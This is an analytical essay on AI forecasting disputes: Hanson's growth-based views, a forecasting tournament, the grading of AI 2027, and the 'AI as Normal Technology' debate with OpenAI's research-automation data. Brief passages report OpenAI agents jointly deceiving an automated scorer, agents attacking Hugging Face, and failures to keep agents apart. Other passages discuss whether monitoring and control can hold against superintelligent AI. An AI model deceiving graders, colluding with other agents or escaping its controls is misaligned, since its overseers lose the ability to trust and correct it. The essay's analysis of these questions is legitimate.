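Hanson returned to the sparse data in a 2024 debate, which Shapira wrote up in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*. He was willing to drop animal brains and use only the eras for which there are estimates of world output. That avoids comparing brain size with economic output, but it leaves two speed-ups instead of three. His better reply was that nobody has to trust the extrapolation blindly, because anyone who tracked the right quantity could see past accelerations as they happened, and people now track economic growth in detail. He said the next acceleration would take about five years,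 not a weekend.

Hanson also explained why he puts the chance of AI doom below 1 percent. The scenario requires that a weak system improves enormously, that nobody stops it, that its abilities are broad, that it acts on plans of its own, that it escapes human control, that its values drift from its makers', and that no other AI resists. If these seven conditions are independent and each has a 50 percent chance, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 percent. Shapira objected that the conditions aren't independent, and that one can make any position look unlikely by splitting it up. If the first has a 50 percent chance and each of the others has an 80 percent chance once those before it hold, the chance of all seven is 13 percent. Hanson accepted that a common cause would change the result, but asked what it was. Shapira's answer was intelligence far above human level, which would make monitoring,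 control and resistance all likely to fail. Hanson doubts that intelligence is one thing that can shoot up in this way, so the dispute over the arithmetic leads back to the old argument about unity.

### Software, an industrial revolution or a new species

Most of these disagreements come from the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes of past events, these classes have different histories, and there is no rule for choosing the right one. Three classes come up often in discussions of AI.

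| AI as | Past cases | Pace they suggest | Who ends up in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Seventy years of programs and AI research | Many small gains, perhaps over centuries | Owners and customers, who test products and change suppliers |
| An industrial revolution | The moves to farming and to industry | A few years of acceleration across the whole economy | Many competing owners, humans among them |
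| A new intelligent species | Humans among the other animals | Too fast for the other species to adapt | The newcomers, who are many individuals |

Hanson uses the first two. He still bases his account of control on organisations, whose leaders divert some of the income to themselves at the expense of owners and customers. He thinks humans could bear this loss even if AI made it two or four times as large, because they would own shares in an enormously richer economy.

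Shapira prefers the third class. Hanson had argued that it is hard for small parts of the world to outgrow the rest for long, and that the safest prediction is that the whole world will speed up together. Shapira replied that this holds only for humans. Apes are losing their habitat, and horses stopped sharing in economic growth once people no longer needed them for transport. Tigers had a few decades to react to the Industrial Revolution, but they would need hundreds of thousands of years to evolve a response. Hanson answered that other animals had no way to monitor humans or coordinate against them, whereas people have institutions for both.

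So the forecast depends on who counts as part of "the world" that grows together. The growth data can't resolve this, because whoever compiled them had already decided to count only human output. The species comparison, though, does not support the idea of a single AI, because humans competed and fought among themselves the whole time they were displacing other animals. Someone who takes this precedent seriously can reject that idea and still be very worried.

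A fourth class consists of earlier alarms. Hanson counts bursts of excitement about automation in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, each set off by impressive demonstrations and followed by disappointment. Shapira thinks these carry no information about systems near human level, much as a pile of uranium does nothing dramatic until it reaches critical mass. Even someone who trusts this class completely should not dismiss the present boom. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a short record, gives an event that has failed to happen *n* times in a row a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) next time, which is 20 percent after three false alarms.

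A sensible forecaster would use several reference classes and give more weight to those that predict well. By that standard, the software class now deserves less weight, at least on the pace of progress in language and mathematics. The industrial class has done well on the number of competing suppliers, but its main prediction, that the whole economy will grow faster, remains untested. The species class yields few predictions that anyone could check in time.

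### A tournament for forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested whether skilled forecasters and specialists would agree about such risks after debating them. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months. Some were experts in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate, and the others were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions. They completed four stages of forecasting and discussion, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

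The organisers had hoped that the experts and superforecasters would converge, but *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they didn't. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened before, so the tournament was also a rough test of the outside view.

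By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
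| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Both also expected too much from green technology, so they were not underestimating new technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both areas, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

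One result favours Hanson. Individual participants did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, and the median of all forecasts did not clearly beat it. The rule did well partly because some questions were about quantities that change slowly. Still, trusting trends too much is not why people underestimated AI. AI trends were already steep by 2022, and extending a steep trend is different from arguing that AI must progress slowly because most technologies do.

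None of this shows whose estimate of extinction is better. FRI found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so one can't simply side with the participants who scored best. Waiting won't help much either. Superforecasters gave humanity a 99.6 percent chance of still being here in 2100 and experts gave it 97 percent, so survival would shift the odds between them by less than 3 percent. Questions that resolve in 2030 may be more useful. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9 percent.

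### The record of the worried

Forecasters who expected AI sooner have made mistakes too. The mathematician I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought it more likely than not that by the end of the twentieth century someone would build a machine far cleverer than any human. Hanson's growth paper mentions Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected a desktop computer to match the computing ability of a human brain in roughly the mid-2020s. Some observers thought computers might then replace most human labour, but this has not happened.

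Foom is harder to score because its early supporters seldom gave dates. Someone who in 2008 gave it a 10 percent chance, spread evenly over the following century, should still give it a little over 8 percent after eighteen years without it, so its absence is only weak evidence against it. How AI has progressed is stronger evidence. The original scenario starts with one small venture, but the most general systems so far have come from a few companies with very large budgets and rivals only months behind. Even if the threshold for an explosion still lies ahead, a small, obscure project now looks much less likely to start one than it did in 2008.

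Hanson's reassurances have also become dated. In March 2023 he wrote that chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which would be broadly capable agents that had hidden intentions and could improve themselves. Three years later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents planned together to deceive an automated scorer. They did not improve themselves or take over anything, but he can no longer draw that contrast.

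The most detailed forecast from the worried side is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI at a fictional company, OpenBrain, advances from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. The scenario also includes dated predictions for the months before. The AI Futures Project graded these itself in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

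The errors went in both directions. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of programming tasks that AI could do grew at 66 percent of the pace in the project's published graph, which contained an error, and at 104 percent of the pace in its underlying model. The forecasters graded their own work, which could have tempted them to be generous, but they chose the less flattering of two ways to average the results. The other would have given 75 or 84 percent.

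An outside count from April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, is more favorable. Of 53 predictions, it rates 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four as behind, and 22 as still emerging or not yet testable. Many of the successes were easy because they described things that were already true or nearly true when AI 2027 came out, as the project admits of some of its own predictions.

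The predictions that made the scenario famous are not due until 2027. The project calculated that, at 65 percent of the original pace, the progression from automated programming to superintelligence would end by mid-2029, or by mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing and staff. Its lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, had delayed his median date for automated programming to late 2029, then in spring 2026 moved it up to mid-2028. Others who take AI risk seriously have expected progress to be slower than it was. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reports that a January prediction about the length of tasks AI could manage already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

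### When the date is wrong

A forecast about AI includes a date, a speed and a number of actors, and it can be wrong about one without being wrong about the others. In Hanson's growth forecast, the change comes late but happens fast and involves many parties. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates by years in both directions while still expecting the last stretch before superintelligence to take a year or two. If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2027, the project's scenario will have been wrong about the date, but that will not show whether the last stretch is fast.

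However, Hanson's own argument links the date human-level AI arrives to how suddenly it arrives. If many small advances make the date predictable to within about 10 percent, as he told AI Impacts, then his estimate of 180 to 380 more years from 2012 makes human-level AI before 2170 very unlikely. If AI does most jobs by 2050, either progress came in bigger lumps than he thought or the researchers misjudged how far they had to go. The second explanation looks more plausible at present, because most broad measures of AI have risen steadily. An early arrival would therefore count against Hanson's timing but give little support to foom.

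The gap between competitors, unlike the dates, is evidence about whether AI is one thing. *AI 2027* put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 the AI Futures Project judged the real lead among the top American companies to be between zero and two months. The forecast erred modestly in the direction Hanson complained about, even though its forecasters had filled in far more detail than his theory of far views would predict.

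Timing matters most in deciding what to do now, and Hanson's advice to wait depends on it. He told AI Impacts that a dozen people thinking about the subject might be fine, but allowed that building a research field makes sense once the time it takes roughly matches the time left. His advice is reasonable if two centuries remain, but badly wrong if only twenty years do, even if AI turns out to be exactly as gradual and divided as he expects. In the same interview, Hanson also said that if alarms come too early, the public may have learned to ignore them by the time the danger is real.

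## Normal technology or not: the dispute of 2025 and 2026

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the fullest recent case for expecting AI to follow the course of earlier technologies. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, "AI as Normal Technology", in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. Like Hanson, they object to exempting AI from the lessons of history. They also object to picturing AI as a separate species, or as an agent that determines its own future. Unlike Hanson, they offer no psychological explanation for why people think this way.

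Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can have large effects. They think AI could eventually automate most mental work, but they expect that this will take decades and that people will stay in control.

### Four stages, each with its own delay

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, laws and habits adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example. Language models were the invention and AI code editors the innovation. Adoption has begun, with some people using the editors to make simple apps for themselves,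 and diffusion might lead to software tailored to each individual.

Turning a method into a product takes time because a system that usually works may still fail too often to sell. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more testing on real roads, which supplied better data. This took more than two decades because developers couldn't let unsafe cars learn by crashing on public roads. Much of the knowledge in a firm is also unwritten, so an AI system can't learn it by reading.

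Safety concerns then slow adoption. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

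Electrification is their main example of slow diffusion. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

The later stages feed back into the earlier ones, because developers learn what to fix from people who use the product. Slow diffusion therefore delays the next round of invention as well as the benefits of the last one. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI diffusion was slower in 2024 than headlines suggested. A study found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Both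 ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40 percent of their working hours to raise productivity by 10 percent.

### What they infer about risk

If AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, people can act at every stage before that. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit an AI system's power than rely on giving it the right values. They borrow methods from older fields, such as granting a program only the access its task requires, and adding circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a set limit. They expect market pressure to help. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that market pressure did not work the same way on social media, because harm from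 a recommendation algorithm is much harder to trace to the company responsible than a car crash is.

They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intent on a disastrous scale, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. In their example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important job.

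Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that build resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of shocks. They oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, because when everyone relies on a few models, a fault in one could spread everywhere. Like Hanson, they prefer many suppliers, but they want regulators to fill the gaps that markets leave.

The attack on Hugging Face fits this account poorly, because the agents caused harm during development, before any customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that Hugging Face's ordinary security caught the intruders, which is the kind of defence they recommend. But their paperclip robot misbehaves while its owners are watching, whereas OpenAI's leaders did not understand what its agents were doing until after the attack.

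### The loop inside the laboratory

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, instead predicts that AI companies will use their own systems to do AI research. Better systems would speed up the research, which would produce still better systems, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Progress would accelerate sharply once AI could do all of the research, though without a sudden break.

Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and factories would hardly affect such a loop. The AI Futures Project cares most about early adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. The companies are skilled at using AI and face little regulation. The forecasters argue that once one of these companies has superintelligence, it can use it to remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

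Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces the difference between the two forecasts to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that there is no fast route to an AI general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and to their reliance on people choosing to keep humans in charge, even when giving up control would be advantageous. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is partly advice to make that choice. If people ignore the advice, AI could stop being normal even if the essay's account of diffusion is right.

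### The reply and the answers to it

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the writer Scott Alexander and his colleagues dispute six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They answered the main objections but declined to go through all six in order, because they thought Alexander and his colleagues had mostly talked past them.

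**Slow diffusion.** Alexander argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious institutions, set the pace of diffusion. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. He cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a tool, or trying it, is not diffusion. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on a given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but often to transcribe notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before.

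The figures of 76 and 12 percent can't be measuring the same behaviour, and neither shows how often AI changed a treatment. Alexander's point about how AI gets into hospitals still seems right to me, because anyone with a phone can bring in a chatbot without approval, which nobody could have done with the old sepsis tool.

**Speed limits.** Alexander sees no law of nature behind the two decades that self-driving cars needed, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. He attributes the delay to AI's inefficient use of data, which may improve. A reader who had taught people to ride motorcycles objected that learners seem to start with much of the skill, perhaps from evolution, and that an AI would lack this head start. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others, as they once neglected neural networks. Alexander agrees that this could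 happen, but he considers self-improvement the key disagreement and was surprised that they gave it so little space. They explained that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system.

**Superintelligence.** Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence forms a single scale, and care more about power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Alexander replies that size is hard to define too, yet a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor also make two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander sees no reason why performance should stop improving at the human level, since the best human forecasters have kept getting better. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that they meant people equipped with good tools, whose performance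 can improve too.

Results published since then challenge both predictions. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from a gap of 20 points in spring 2025. The forecasting prediction still holds because the AI systems have not outperformed the humans, but another year of similar progress would refute it. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out this sort of test in advance, arguing that people often give to charity willingly. Their objection is reasonable, but it leaves a prediction that researchers would struggle to test ethically.

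**Control without alignment.** Alexander accepts monitoring and restricted access for AI near the human level. He compares using them against a much more capable AI to relying on a good password when a national intelligence agency is after you. Spy agencies also check their own staff's loyalty, and he thinks developers will likewise need systems that don't want to harm them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control without alignment doesn't even seem particularly hard, which sounds too confident given OpenAI's failure to keep its agents apart in July 2026.

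**Speculative risks.** Alexander denies that one can separate speculative risks from ordinary ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had offered nuclear war as an example of an ordinary risk, but forecasters disagree about its probability by up to a factor of ten. He also cites a March 2020 column in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two responses to the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections, and "base-raters" pointed out that the world seldom changes quickly. The base-raters were using an outside view and were wrong. One example can't show how often outside views fail, as Alexander half concedes by mentioning the scare over Halley's Comet in 1910. It is hard to deny his more modest point that being very unsure whether something is safe is no reason to act as if it were.

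**Distant risks.** The essay does not cover risks beyond a world with much more advanced AI than today's, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned for computers. Alexander guesses that this puts the really difficult period 50 to 100 years away. He argues that some preparation would be worthwhile even if the risks are that distant, because earlier generations could have made a problem like antibiotic resistance much smaller. Hanson gives the opposite advice, which is to save the money for later.

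### Where the two teams agree

The dispute became clearer in November 2025, when members of both teams signed *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. The article grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where participants from both sides looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed and found none.

The central term in the statement is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. The teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed within the next decade, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would have failed in that case. The three *AI 2027* forecasters who signed gave median dates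 of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival.

The two teams also agree on many policy questions. They say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. They want outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. They think it would be dangerous for AI to improve itself rapidly in secret, whether or not this led to superintelligence.

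One of their shared expectations already looks wrong. Both camps thought AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but if mathematics counts, it did so in 2026. Even the more worried team underestimated AI's progress here, so agreement between rival camps does not guarantee a good forecast.

### Where the feedback has to come from

The remaining dispute is whether a few companies can develop strong AGI by themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would require feedback from real-world use, which no company can speed up. The AI Futures Project thinks research inside the laboratory would be enough.

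A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each generation of AI takes *r* years of research, followed by *d* years of use in the world before developers know what to fix. If AI makes the research *s* times as fast, then

time per generation = *r*/*s* + *d*

If research takes one year and use in the world takes two, making research ten times as fast cuts the total from 3 years to 2.1, so progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. If no outside use is needed, *d* is zero and progress is ten times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept any speedup in research and still forecast slow change, provided *d* is large.

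The delay differs between fields. It is almost zero in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and it was short when Claude translated Bun, which already had thorough tests. In medicine it can be years. AI research lies in between. Its experiments need no patients, but they use scarce computing power, and a test score may not show whether people will find a model useful. The essay's example is GPT-4, which reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of candidates on the American bar exam, which is little evidence of whether it could practise law.

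### What OpenAI's agents can do

The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November that estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. The estimated rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success depends heavily on the type of work. The table also includes two figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

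| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |

In October agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. At that modest level of reliability, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months, roughly in line with the trend METR measured on its tests. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds from OpenAI's data that the length of task agents complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected. Both findings can be right, because agents may complete longer tasks some of the time well before they do so reliably.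 A company that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs the higher level of reliability.

Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this could explain part of the improvement. The results could overstate the improvement if people learned which tasks suit agents, or understate it if they started giving agents harder ones.

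Completing tasks is different from speeding up research as a whole. If agents did a fraction *f* of all the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is less than twice as fast at 46 percent, ten times at 90 percent and a hundred times at 99 percent. So a company could automate half of its research and only double its speed, while automating the last tenth would add more speed than automating the first nine tenths. This is why one team can be reassured by the same figures that alarm the other.

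Coming up with ideas looks like the hardest part of AI research to automate, and people still do it. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with an agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last.

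The use of agents has grown much faster than the measured results. According to iXBT, the work agents do each day rose elevenfold, from half a working day per researcher to 5.7 working days. Infobae dates the increase from May. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year, so recent progress is only about 17 percent faster.

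This comparison only slightly favours Narayanan and Kapoor, because most of the period since August 2025 came before the surge in agents, and a model that agents helped to build appears months after they did the work. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier is evidence against their view. The results may conflict because the two companies differ or because progress was measured differently.

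An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), identifies some of the bottlenecks. Computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run, and the tasks that resist automation take up more of their time. Very little of what agents produced was high-level planning. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

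Narayanan and Kapoor put the most stress on a different bottleneck, waiting for the rest of society. They wrote in their essay that there had been no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even without regulation. OpenAI's research department is now such an example. Its researchers increased their use of agents elevenfold in about five months, in work that both teams consider consequential.

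The outside world can still slow a laboratory down. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking ability, and the computing power assigned to that class of model fell by 59 percent in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. A rule that covers one model may therefore redirect research more than slow it.

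### What is happening outside

Revenue is a rough guide to how far AI has spread, since it shows what customers will pay for. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's expectations. The agents had improved a great deal since March, so, as the essay predicts, better AI inside a laboratory does not automatically lead to more sales.

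But two flat months at one company are weak evidence about AI in general. Some early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and customers can switch to competitors. Google's newest model was gaining market share, and Anthropic had won many business customers. OpenAI says its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. Annualised revenue is also an informal measure, extrapolated to a year from a short period, sometimes a single day. Even after the pause, OpenAI's $50 billion is about two and a half times its figure for 2025. Few factories in Edison's time can have increased their electricity spending that fast.

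Revenue also matters to the other side of the argument, because the loop inside the laboratory depends on outside money. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, has $130 billion on its balance sheet and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. At this year's rate, the $130 billion would last nearly three years. The scenario in *AI 2027* can happen without hospitals adopting AI quickly, but only if customers or investors pay for the research until it succeeds.

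Productivity is harder to judge. The estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor relied on is more than two years old, and its method suits chatbots better than agents. It starts from the hours people spend using AI, but an agent works while its user does something else. An OpenAI researcher who runs agents for the equivalent of nearly six working days each day would count as using AI for at most one working day. Someone measuring diffusion now would need to know how much finished work agents deliver and how much of it people have to redo.

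In high-stakes work, the pace of AI adoption depends on who decides. Adoption has been slow where an institution has to approve a system, as with the sepsis tool or a driverless car, and failures have slowed it further. It is faster where individuals can decide for themselves. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. Armed forces may be an exception among institutions. The US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in 2025, more than a year before the equivalent event in *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures, so their account doesn't cover one of the three adopters that matter most to their opponents.

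### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, because it concerns what happens after a breakthrough. A lot of evidence, including most of what AI did in 2026, therefore can't count against it. But they say that strong AGI within a decade would refute it, and that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about the whole picture, not just a detail.

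A commenter on the forum thread *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying in an interview that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Fairly general assistants are now on sale. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) describes OpenAI's version, which can browse the web, send email and buy things through its user's accounts. Whether these assistants meet his condition depends on how often they fail at ordinary errands, which sales figures don't measure.

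The AI Futures Project has been less explicit about what would refute its model, but two outcomes would count against it. If agents come to do nearly all the research at several companies and capabilities keep rising at about 14 to 16 points a year, the feedback loop is much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes. The forecasters also treat certain tests of AI research skill as important evidence of how close full automation is. If AI systems pass those tests and companies still need about as many human researchers as before, the tests were misleading, as Narayanan and Kapoor have argued.

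OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. If it succeeds and keeps publishing the figures, outsiders could compare how fast its models improve before and after, which would help to decide the dispute. Steady improvement would suggest that the obstacles to faster progress lie outside the laboratory, while a sharp acceleration would mean that the laboratory had not needed to wait for the rest of the world.
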